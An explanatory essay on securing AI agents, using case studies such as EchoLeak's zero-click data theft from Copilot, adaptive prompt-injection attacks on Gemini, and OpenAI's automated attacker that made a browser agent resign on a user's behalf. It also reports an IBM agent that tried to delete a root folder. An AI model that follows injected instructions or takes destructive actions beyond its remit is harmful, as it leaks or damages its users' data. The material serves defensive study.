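# Security engineering as a skill for AI engineers, and whether outside firms can replace it

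## Securing an AI system: the work and who can do it

Computer security is the work of stopping people from making a system do what its owner has forbidden. It differs from ordinary quality control because there is an adversary. A product team can often tolerate a fault that one customer in a million encounters, but a security team cannot, because an attacker who learns of the fault will trigger it on purpose every time. Engineers call such a fault a vulnerability, and they call a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities an exploit.

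An AI product contains a model, which is a program that learned its behaviour from data, and a good deal of conventional software around it. Model builders are the engineers and researchers who design, train or integrate the model and whose main job is not security. Security specialists are people whose main job is to find, prevent or repair weaknesses that an attacker could use. A company that sells an AI product has to decide how much security its model builders must learn and how much of the security work it can hand to outsiders.

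### What can go wrong with an email assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads a user's email, sends replies in the user's name and opens web pages. A language model chooses each action. Ordinary code fetches the messages, passes them to the model, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. Software that runs in this loop is called an agent.

Some possible flaws in an AI system that handles email have nothing to do with the model. A programmer may leave the key to the mail server in a public code repository, or the code that fetches messages may never check whether the person asking owns the mailbox. The tools that model builders use every day can introduce more flaws. In an introduction to its in-house AI red team, NVIDIA points out that MLflow and TensorBoard, two popular programs for tracking training runs, require no login by default, and that people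 often start Jupyter notebook servers with the login switched off.

Other flaws lie in the model's behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has told it to refuse. For example, the assistant's own user might use one to make it write a convincing fraud letter. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. A stranger might send an email containing a request to forward last month's invoices to another address. When the assistant opens the email to summarise it, it forwards the invoices. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes almost the same case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that the victim is often the user. Prompt injection against a system that can act, like this assistant, is called agent hijacking.

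The cause is an old problem in computing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the model receives the developer's trusted instructions and the stranger's untrusted email as a single input, with no clear separation between them.

Some flaws arise only where the model and the software meet. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security reported to Microsoft a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files but cannot send mail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider's email carried instructions that got past Microsoft's injection filter. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the model put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer. The chat window fetched the image automatically, which sent the text out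 without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which the window could load images, but the permitted sites included a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. Loading images automatically is normal on the web and mostly harmless, but here the addresses were written by a model that strangers could instruct.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a route for sending data out. The email assistant has all three by design, and it can send data out either by sending mail or by opening web pages. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an attack using the web route, in which an email made a Gemini-powered assistant open a web address and leak the user's mail.

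### Five tasks

The work begins with a threat model, a statement of what the company is protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do. In Reddy and Gujral's threat model for Copilot, the attacker wants internal files and messages, has no account and cannot query the assistant, but can email an employee who at least occasionally uses Copilot. For the email assistant, the company would add that an attacker may want to send mail in the user's name, and that the user may be the attacker, since jailbreaks come from users. If the builders worry only about misbehaving users, nobody will think to test the assistant against attacks that arrive through its inbox. Writing a threat model takes knowledge of the product, its data and what its owner would most hate to lose, along with some idea of how attackers operate. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*,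 a Microsoft study based on interviews at 28 organisations, assigned threat modelling to the model's developers because it addresses the impact of an attack on the business. They left the likelihood of an attack to an independent security team that would attack the system.

Designers decide what the assistant is allowed to do. NIST wrote in 2025 that no current defence against injection gives full protection, and that designers may therefore plan for attacks that get through. For example, one model could read incoming mail but be unable to send anything, and pass only the sender, date and category to a second model that can send. The company could also make the assistant ask the user before it writes to a new address. Both measures apply least privilege, the long-standing rule that each component gets only the access it needs. A request for information about agent security in the Federal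 Register (2026) notes that some organisations protect their agents with established practices such as least privilege, while others use newer methods specific to AI, such as ranking whose instructions take priority. Restrictions can also make the assistant less useful. Microsoft's patches for EchoLeak reportedly included options to keep external messages out of Copilot's view in certain contexts, and Reddy and Gujral concede that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. A designer has to understand access control and how models treat text, and also has to guess how much inconvenience users will accept.

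Finding flaws in the finished assistant takes at least two kinds of expertise. NVIDIA expects its offensive security staff, who attack systems for a living, to be equipped for technical vulnerabilities and machine-learning researchers for flaws in models, but it prefers to put them on the same team or on adjacent ones. Its own example suggests why. A developer feeds a model's output straight into a command that runs it as program code. A tester who knows only software may not realise that a stranger's email can control that output, and one who knows only models may see nothing worse than an odd reply.

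Someone then has to judge whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, and repair it. EchoLeak shows why it is a mistake to judge each part of a system separately. A link in Copilot's answer leaked nothing unless the user clicked it. An image needed no click, but the rule on permitted sites blocked it. The Teams service, on its own, was a convenient way to preview pages. Combined, they made an attack rated 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's common severity scale, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Judging an attack on a model also means accounting for chance, because an attack that fails once may work on the next try. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. Email costs almost nothing to send, so anyone assessing the assistant should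 assume many attempts.

Whoever makes the repair has to choose whether to retrain the model, tighten the filter, stop the chat window from loading images, or close the gap in the Teams service. To choose well, they need to know the code and what depends on it, and somebody must have the authority to make the change. Microsoft had begun its repairs by April 2025 and deployed the full fix on its servers in May, about four months after the first report.

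The last task, checking the repair, is easy to do badly. Resending the original email shows only that the assistant now resists that email. A better test is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs against the particular defence. On the office tasks in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated hijacking scenarios, CAISI found that the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of the tasks, and these succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks they had held back. The percentages are old, since the model dates from October 2024, but leading models were still vulnerable in a later public contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 of these models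 and hijacked each one at least once.

NIST wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but acknowledges that this is often difficult and slow. As a result, new defences tend to look strong until an unforeseen attack arrives. Whoever tests a defence needs an attacker's skill and a close understanding of how it works. They must also confirm that the assistant still handles legitimate mail, much of which consists of requests.

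### Who can do the work

Model builders are the obvious candidates to secure an AI system, since they already know it. In-house security specialists work for the same company but may not sit near the builders. In the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues visited, the developer and the person responsible for security worked on different teams, worked on the same team, or were the same person, depending on the organisation's size. In-house testers are employed by the organisation that develops the system they test.

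Contracted testers work for an outside firm that the developer pays. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre vets firms that do this work for government departments and critical infrastructure, under a scheme described in its *CHECK penetration testing*. Independent testers are neither employed by the developer nor under contract to it. They may be academics, hobbyists, or a company such as Aim Security examining another company's product. They choose their own targets and usually see only what a customer sees. Some later collect a reward from the developer, which makes them somewhat like contracted testers, but nobody assigned them the work.

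Government institutes fit none of these descriptions. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are not suppliers to the developers, but they can test by agreement with them, which may give the institutes access that a stranger would never get. Different kinds of testers can also work together. In the contest CAISI describes, the security firm Gray Swan was the host, members of the public carried out the attacks, and both institutes analysed the data with several AI companies.

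### Penetration tests, red-teaming, audits and bug bounties

A company that brings in testers must also decide what to ask of them and how much to show them. Black-box testers work with only the system's inputs and outputs. White-box testers can also see the design, the code, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or internal records. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* notes that white-box testers can analyse logic flaws that are hard to find from outside. It also describes grey-box testing, which gives testers partial access, such as an ordinary user's account.

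| | Who sets the scope | Access | What the testers deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The owner, in agreement with the testers | Anything from black-box to white-box | A report on each vulnerability, with evidence, a severity rating and a proposed repair |
| Red-teaming | The owner names a target; the testers choose the route | Usually what the imagined attacker would have | An account of whether and how the attack succeeded |
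| Audit | Stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or the company's own claims | Non-public systems, records and staff, to varying depth | A judgement on which others can rely |
| Bug bounty | The owner, in published rules | Usually that of any user | Individual vulnerabilities, for which the owner pays by severity |

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to get past a system's security features, but official definitions differ on what access the testers have. NIST's glossary entry *Penetration testing* includes one definition in which assessors use all available documentation, including source code, and another in which they mimic real attackers. Testers are also limited by time, resources and skills, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. A clean report on the email assistant therefore means that a particular group of testers found nothing in the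 time they had, and its reader needs to know whether they saw the code.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. In conventional security, the aim is to gain access. Defence Digital's *Meet the hackers* (2022), from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes teams that break in however they can, including by phishing, and leave others to catalogue vulnerabilities. The term is used more loosely in AI, and NIST's glossary applies it to any structured effort to find flaws, including undesirable behaviour. Two weeks of red-teaming on the email assistant might therefore mean that someone tried to steal a mailbox or collected offensive replies.

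An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it can be worth its price without finding any new flaws. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for the most capable AI systems, ranging from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a top level where they could rule out serious deception. According to the paper, the best current practice is at the lowest level, and the upper two are not yet feasible. The paper also warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information, and that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often.

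A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. People who work for the rewards have little reason to look for flaws that its rules exclude from payment. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and directs content violations to other channels.

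### Two separate questions

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether model builders must become security experts, and whether outsiders can substitute for knowledge inside the company. *Penetration testing* (2016), guidance for the UK government's digital services, tells teams that are unsure what to test to consult a security expert in their organisation or a qualified third party, as though either would do.

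Whether AI engineers need security expertise is a separate question from whether outside firms can replace it. NVIDIA's mixed team suggests that builders can manage without full expertise when they work with people who have it, but those people are colleagues, so the team's success is not evidence about a firm that visits for two weeks. Even if outside firms found every flaw an insider would, the builders of the email assistant would still have decided, months before any tester arrived, whether the model that reads strangers' mail should also be able to send replies. A customer about to hand over its mailboxes might also want an assessment from someone who had not built the assistant, even if every builder were a security expert.

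## What model builders know about security, and what training changes

Researchers began asking model builders about security around 2020, when most of the builders' models did jobs such as sorting images or forecasting sales. They asked about attacks on the learned model itself, which are studied in a field called adversarial machine learning. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input, such as a photograph, so that the finished model misjudges it. Attackers can also copy a model by sending it many queries, or use its answers to work out whose records were in the training data. The researchers did not ask about prompt injection, so their early results don't show whether builders understood it.

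### Surveys and interviews from 2020 to 2023

Siva Kumar and colleagues found that only 5 of the 28 organisations they studied claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, although 22 of the 28 were in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their machine-learning systems (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28). Many of the security staff also mistakenly expected the algorithms in popular libraries such as TensorFlow to be secure against manipulation already.

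A year later, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual practitioners for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Of the 83 in their final sample, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks the questionnaire described. The true figure among model builders may well be higher, because the respondents were unpaid volunteers who knew the survey was about security and privacy. About two-thirds said securing models was important or very important, but they knew no more about attacks and defences than the rest.

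People who had worked with machine learning for longer knew more about security, although the correlation was modest (0.36). People who developed their own models or tools also scored higher than those who only applied existing libraries. Academic degrees made no detectable difference. Only 30% had learned anything about security at university, while nearly three-quarters said they had picked it up in practice.

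Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners to assess their own knowledge. About 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of machine-learning security, and fewer than one in five claimed all three. These figures probably overstate what practitioners know, because nine people declined to fill in the questionnaire after looking at it. They felt they knew too little, had never met the topic or did not think it relevant to their field.

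The same survey suggests why many builders were not worried. About 17% of respondents had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five described something the researchers could classify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. A builder with limited time in 2022 may have been sensible to spend it on access control instead of defending against evasion attacks.

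Surveys of this kind measure how many people have heard of an attack, but not what they believe about it. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 practitioners at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. The participants repeatedly confused attacks on the model with ordinary break-ins. One said that an attacker attempting evasion would have to know which keys the company used. Another thought that poisoning the model would first require getting through Google's cloud infrastructure, although poisoned data could come in through user uploads.

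Thirteen of the 15 model builders mentioned an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that makes the model harder to attack, such as having a person check new data, but they had often added it for other reasons. Many of the 15 described whole workflows, which gave them an advantage over academic researchers, who tend to study a single model in isolation. Six pointed out that their workflows contained several models or pipelines. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, depended on connections between the parts of such a system.

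*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports similar confusions. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through a freelancing site, and left security out of the job advertisement to avoid attracting enthusiasts. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Two participants had some idea of how an attack might happen but were wrong about where the attacker would be. One worked for a company that offered its models to customers through a public interface, and believed that an attacker could craft misleading inputs only after getting deep into the company's back end. In fact, anyone who can send inputs and see the outputs can try it. The other, who worked in banking, trusted the security team to stop attackers before they reached the model, although clients could query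 the model directly.

### People who build agents

There is less evidence on people who build with language models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the latest comparison of the two groups, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, so it is older than its date suggests. Respondents with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no detectable difference. With 12 respondents and six statistical tests, this is weak evidence at most, and engineers who are concerned about attacks are not necessarily skilled at security.

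*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) is a more useful source. It draws on interviews with 35 agent developers from different teams at IBM. Fourteen raised the risk that an agent would leak personal data or company secrets. Ten worried about attacks on the tools and systems their agents could reach, or about damage the agents might do there. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect every step from prompt injection.

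Many had also acted on these worries. Nine of the 35 limited which data and tools their agents could use, eleven filtered inputs and outputs, and seven made the agent wait for a person to approve or revise its actions. NIST describes much the same restrictions for designers who expect some injections to get through. Few of the freelancers in the 2023 study could have described comparable protections for their models.

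We can't conclude that builders in general have caught up, because IBM has an internal AI ethics board and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already worked on the risks of their agents. Even these developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their restrictions worked. One of them learned from the company's cybersecurity team that an agent had been trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that holds everything else on a computer.

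*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that other builders still give quality and correctness priority over security, although 69% of the agents in the survey retrieve confidential data. 52% of the deployments serve a company's own employees, but that gives limited protection against outsiders. EchoLeak reached Copilot, which also serves employees, through an outsider's email.

Developers who write code with AI assistants have had to invent their own safeguards. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), some developers restricted what the assistant could do, or asked it about any remaining security concerns once the program worked. The less experienced developers were the most likely to have no such habits, and they had no formal guidance to follow instead.

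### Knowledge, incentives and responsibility

Model builders may do little about security because they do not know enough about it, lack the time or a reason to act, or think it is someone else's job. An employer needs to know which reason applies, since a course addresses only the first. The interviews contain evidence for all three.

| | Do not know enough | Lack time or a reason to act | See it as someone else's job |
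|---|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues, 15 interviews | Most knew few attacks and confused them with ordinary break-ins | 7 doubted that attackers had the motive or ability | 4 placed responsibility elsewhere |
| Mink and colleagues, 21 interviews | Nearly half had not heard of the field | Several cited deadlines, cost or lost accuracy | Several named another role; only 1 had a dedicated team |
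| Lee and colleagues, 35 interviews | 9 said agents were too new for established guidance or expertise | 22 cited engineering cost, 12 lost performance, 9 time pressure | 15 described limited ownership of some risks |

Interviewees at IBM mentioned engineering cost more than twice as often as missing guidance. Cost may not be the bigger obstacle elsewhere, because the study would have excluded developers who had never heard of prompt injection. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they had no time than that they did not understand the problem.

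Much of the ignorance in Mink and colleagues' study looks like a result of incentives. Participants learned what their projects, employers and degree courses required, and these hardly ever required anything about attacks on models. One participant had taken security certifications to convince large clients. The only one who recalled such attacks as part of an assigned task worked for a defence contractor and said the team saw them all the time. Grosse and colleagues found a related pattern among organisations, which had more protective measures if they had already experienced a circumvention of an AI system or thought one likely.

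Motivation is also not enough without knowledge. One participant in the 2023 interviews used to promise colleagues a treat if they could break a new model, and they would try any input they could think of. This is a reasonable way to find accidental failures, but a poor substitute for an attacker's systematic search for an input that fools the model.

Cost is a real constraint as well as an excuse. The data scientist who worked for the defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists, who would cost millions of dollars a year with everything they needed. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant said a bank would not accept that loss, and that the security staff, rather than the model builders, would have to adapt. The IBM developers faced a similar trade-off, because an agent with fewer tools is safer but less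 useful.

Training helps least when the problem is who takes responsibility for security. The participant in banking had never worked on a project with the security team. Others in the same study thought that a security programmer, the web developers or the company's owner should deal with attacks on models. At IBM, one team's agent depended on another team's tool, which contained a vulnerability. The tool's owners did not prioritise the repair, so the agent's builders, who knew about the flaw but did not own the code, had to look for workarounds. Some of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues visited passed the responsibility to their suppliers. One rented its machine learning as an online service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

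### What happens when someone asks for security

The easiest step for an employer is to ask developers for secure work. Boenisch and colleagues summarise studies in which Naiakshina and others observed and questioned small groups of computer science students. The students generally put a working program ahead of a secure one, and they used significantly more security measures only when the researchers explicitly asked them to. Even students who knew about security practices did not always write secure programs.

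Braz and colleagues tried something similar with code review in a 2021 experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* They gave 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, code that used input without properly checking it first. Many of those who missed the flaw found it after the researchers warned them it was there, so they evidently had the knowledge but had not been using it. Another 60 could not find the flaw even after the warning.

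The experiment probably overstates how much the warning helps. The participants were looking at the same code a second time, so some of the gain may have come from the extra look. They also learned that the code had a flaw, and nobody can tell reviewers that in ordinary work.

A model builder who asks an AI coding tool for secure code cannot assume that the result will be secure. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two tools each built 100 web applications from fixed specifications, once with a block of security requirements and once without, and the same scanners examined all 400. In an earlier trial with twelve programs, the versions built with security in mind had no high-severity issues. In the larger experiment, the applications built with the security requirements had more high-severity findings in total than those built without them. They also exposed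 more outside software to the scanners, and the author attributes the extra findings to the choice of libraries, not to the requirements themselves. The experiment tested tools, not people, and a scanner's finding is not a working exploit.

### Quiz scores, contests and shipped code

Denim Group tested the security knowledge of about 600 software developers and reported better scores after training. As a security firm, it has an interest in showing that training works. Even if the result is accurate, higher scores show only that developers remember more of the material, not that they will apply it to their own code six months later with a deadline approaching.

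A contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It is closer to real work. Teams write a program to a specification, attack one another's programs and repair their own. Speed and correctness count as well as security, much as they do in a company. In *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make* (2020), Votipka and colleagues analysed 94 submissions and 182 vulnerabilities. They distinguished slips, where a team had the right idea but implemented it incorrectly, from misunderstandings, where the team was wrong about what security required. Misunderstandings caused vulnerabilities in 78% of the submissions, while only 21% contained a slip.

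These contestants already had some security experience. The contest did not test training, so it cannot show how much worse they would have done without that experience, but it does show which mistakes their experience did not prevent. The distinction between slips and misunderstandings also matters for what a course should teach. A colleague or an automated tool can often catch a slip, because the code does something its author never intended. A team that has misunderstood the threat may test its protection, find that it works as designed and ship the flaw. The builder who thought that attackers needed access to the back end made this kind of mistake.

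Training in attacks on AI systems has been tested even less rigorously. Kakkad and colleagues tried two exercises on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. In the easier one, which involved no attack, students trained a model by typing in sentences until it reached 80% confidence on six test cases. In the harder one, they fed malicious messages to a bakery's chatbot until it mistook one of its products for another. Ten of the students specialised in information security and only two in artificial intelligence, so the exercises largely taught machine learning to security students. More students rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated after the exercises than before, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could then build a safer chatbot.

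Mink and colleagues give some reason to doubt that short courses work. Three of their participants had encountered attacks on models at university. All three could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a defence concretely. When the interviewers defined attacks and gave several examples, some participants formed wrong ideas about what an attacker needs or which defences work, and it took a detailed discussion to correct them. An hour's awareness talk might leave engineers with the same wrong ideas and more confidence in them.

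Figures for shipped code do exist for conventional software. In 2001 a worm called Code Red exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server. Early the next year the company stopped new development for two months and paired security experts with its developers to fix known flaws. That work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices that many other companies have since adopted in some form. Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing as Microsoft employees, report that known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of SQL Server, Microsoft's database product.

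No one can say how much of that improvement came from what the developers had learned, because they also had specialists beside them and a new procedure for finding defects. Each comparison is also between two different products, and the number of reported vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people look for them. Still, the Microsoft programme combined instruction with daily work alongside specialists, and other evidence suggests that such contact helps. Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which a security expert's involvement was a key factor behind more frequent security updates. Fewer than a quarter of those developers had access to such an expert.

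None of this work measured whether security training for AI engineers leads to fewer vulnerabilities in the products they ship. A fair test would randomly choose which teams to train, then have the same skilled attackers target every team's next release. The attackers would need to use adaptive attacks, because teams could prepare for a fixed list by memorising it.

Some researchers would rather reduce how much builders need to know. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that securing agents now takes more expertise than typical developers have, and that many rely on vague prompt instructions or on users who cannot judge the risk. It calls for protections that developers can plug in, such as ready-made sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. There would be demand for these, since many participants in the 2023 interviews said they would look for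 a defence already built into a library or cloud service, though none of them knew of one.

Ready-made protection works best when it is on by default. Naiakshina and colleagues concluded that a good programming tool is not enough if developers have to turn on its secure option themselves, because the people who most need the option are the least likely to look for it. Even then, some knowledge remains necessary. A sandbox can keep an agent away from a company's files, but someone who understands the product has to decide which files the agent needs.

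## The argument that only the builders can understand and fix the flaws

If someone who understands a product has to decide what it may do, it seems to follow that this person should understand attackers too. The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding a flaw in an AI system takes knowledge of its design and training.
2. Builders have that knowledge.
3. They cannot hand it over fully in documents or under a contract.
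4. The most serious flaws are design choices, which only builders can change.
5. So builders must themselves have security skill.

The evidence suggests that builders have a large advantage in fixing flaws and a smaller one in finding them. It does not quite show that builders need security engineering skill themselves, because they could work with someone else who has it.

### Finding a flaw without inside knowledge

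In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that several people had already posted successful prompt injections on social media, including one who hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. They could not see how OpenAI had trained the agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, had found a flaw in Perplexity's Comet from the outside, and by December it was warning that all AI browsers were vulnerable to prompt injection, according to a later Fortune report (2025).

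Google DeepMind has measured how often attacks on Gemini succeed when the attacker can't see the user's conversation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation where an attacker has planted instructions. Earlier in the conversation, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends it to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the private information either, so the same planted text has to work on many different users. The researchers tested each text on conversations they had held back and reported the success rate of the most successful one.

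Two of their three main attacks used the probability that Gemini assigned to the response the attacker wanted, which an ordinary user may not be able to see. The third, TAP, used only Gemini's final output. In TAP, a second model writes candidate injections, a program measures how closely each response resembles the desired function call, and the most promising candidates advance to the next round. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, TAP succeeded nearly 100% of the time in nearly all settings. It usually needed fewer queries than the attacks that used the probabilities. Creating a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

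The Google team had some advantages that outsiders would lack. They attacked the model without the public product's guardrails, and nobody limited their queries or banned their accounts. They had to rework TAP, which other researchers had designed for jailbreaks, because its original scoring method did not suit prompt injection. Reworking it took skill at attacking models but no secret knowledge of Gemini.

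The first premise is stronger if "understanding" means knowing what to repair. An outsider who gets the email assistant to forward an invoice has found a flaw, but may not know whether it lies in the model's training, the instructions around it or its permission to send mail. Shi and colleagues tried two similar defences on Gemini 2.0. One described prompt injection, with examples, before the untrusted text, and it barely helped. The other placed a warning after that text, telling the model not to reveal private information, and it helped a great deal. The main difference was the position of the instructions. Choosing between the two defences requires knowing how the system assembles the model's input, which is knowledge of the system's design and has little to do with the model's training.

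### How much builders know about their own models

People who train a model know what data they used and what behaviour they rewarded, but they often cannot predict from this how the model will respond to an attack. Shi and colleagues had been attacking successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and found that its general abilities improved greatly but its resistance to injection did not improve to a similar degree. Some versions that were better at following instructions were easier to attack. The team compared adaptive attacks with attacks designed against the undefended model. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight, and the researchers could only suggest why. They had to attack Gemini to learn about these weaknesses, even though they knew how it had been trained.

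Most companies that build AI products know much less than Google does about the models inside them. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that most enterprises use closed models and cannot retrain them. If the company behind the email assistant rents its model, its builders know which mailboxes and functions the assistant can reach, but they may know little more than a customer about how the model was trained. The model's developer knows about the training but nothing about the mailboxes. The second premise is therefore true of each company only for the part it built.

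### What inside access added at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI makes the strongest public claim for an insider's advantage. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, so it learned from its own successes and failures. While planning an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary.

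OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so an outside tester whose prompt injection fails may learn only that it failed. The in-house attacker can learn more from each attempt because it can read that reasoning and see whether the agent nearly followed the injected instructions, or which phrase the agent flagged as suspicious.

In one of its attacks, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI writes that earlier automated testing had mostly produced simple failures, such as a single unintended action, while this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had appeared neither in OpenAI's human red-teaming nor in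 outside reports. OpenAI released a retrained agent and stronger safeguards in response to a newly discovered class of attacks.

This is the company's account of its own product, and it includes no figures. OpenAI does not say how many new strategies there were or how hard outsiders had looked for them. It credits its inside access to its models, its deep understanding of its defences, and its computing power. OpenAI reports no trial showing whether an outside firm with the same computing power but no reasoning traces would have found most of the same attacks or very few of them.

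At Google, inside access made the most difference after the team had found an attack. Shi and colleagues used their successful injections to generate many thousands more. They paired these with responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, then added the pairs to Gemini 2.5's training, which no outsider could have done. The success rate of a large set of injections developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%.

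A company that stopped there would have been badly misled. The team then ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 and compared the results with those for the undefended Gemini 2.0. In these tests, the attacker tried to obtain a passport number.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Email: Gemini 2.0, then 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0, then 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Final output only | 99.8%, then 53.6% | 100%, then 94.6% |
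| Actor-Critic | Output and probabilities | 66.2%, then 40.8% | 96.8%, then 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Output and probabilities | 74.8%, then 4.2% | 98.6%, then 0% |

The training cut attack success rates by about 47 percentage points on average. Beam Search, which adds strings of random characters to an injection, almost stopped working. But TAP, which writes in ordinary language, remained nearly as effective as before on the calendar function, which the team had left out of the training.

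Shi and colleagues did not compare their findings with those of outside testers. An outsider could in principle have found the same weakness by running TAP on the released product, if Google's guardrails and monitoring had not interfered. But only insiders could attack unreleased versions and retrain the model in response.

In the calendar test, adding the warning to the model's input was a more effective defence than retraining. With the warning, TAP succeeded against the older Gemini 2.0 only 10.8% of the time. It succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with both the training and the warning. A company that rents a model can write such a warning without knowing how the developer trained the model. It would need to test the warning carefully, because one that is too strict could stop the assistant from sending a user's passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to. Shi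 and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test and would do worse against more complex attacks.

### Handing the knowledge to someone else

Much of OpenAI's advantage came from access, which a company can give to other people. OpenAI had already done so. From May 2025 it gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. The institute could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). This is a serious objection to the third premise, because if OpenAI can show its monitors' private reasoning to a government institute, it could presumably show it to a firm under contract.

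The way OpenAI shared this knowledge supports a weaker version of the premise. The two teams met about once a week for months. OpenAI's technical staff worked directly with the institute on specific problems and built custom test configurations in response to its findings. The institute's testers got what they needed because they could ask the builders about flaws that nobody had yet discovered in May, which a document written then could not have covered.

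This doesn't rule out an outside firm, since a contract can provide for meetings as well as documents. But the meetings would take up a lot of the builders' time throughout the project. A firm that gets only a design document and a two-week slot will learn much less.

### Bugs and design flaws

Security specialists were arguing about the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In a 2006 message to the Secure Coding mailing list, Gary McGraw, a software-security consultant, wrote that he had introduced the terms "bugs" and "flaws" in an article about a workshop he chaired in 2003. McGraw defines a bug as a defect that someone can find by looking at code, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. A flaw is a defect in the architecture, which people find by thinking about the design. The examples of flaws in a set of his slides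 include misused cryptography and illogical rules about who can access what.

If the programmer of the email assistant forgets to check who owns a mailbox, a careful reviewer or a scanning tool may catch the bug. Letting one model both read strangers' mail and send replies is a design flaw, which is harder to spot in review because every line of the code may do what its author intended and match the specification. In *Architectural Risk Analysis*, McGraw attributes half of all security problems to design flaws and argues that nobody can find them just by reading code.

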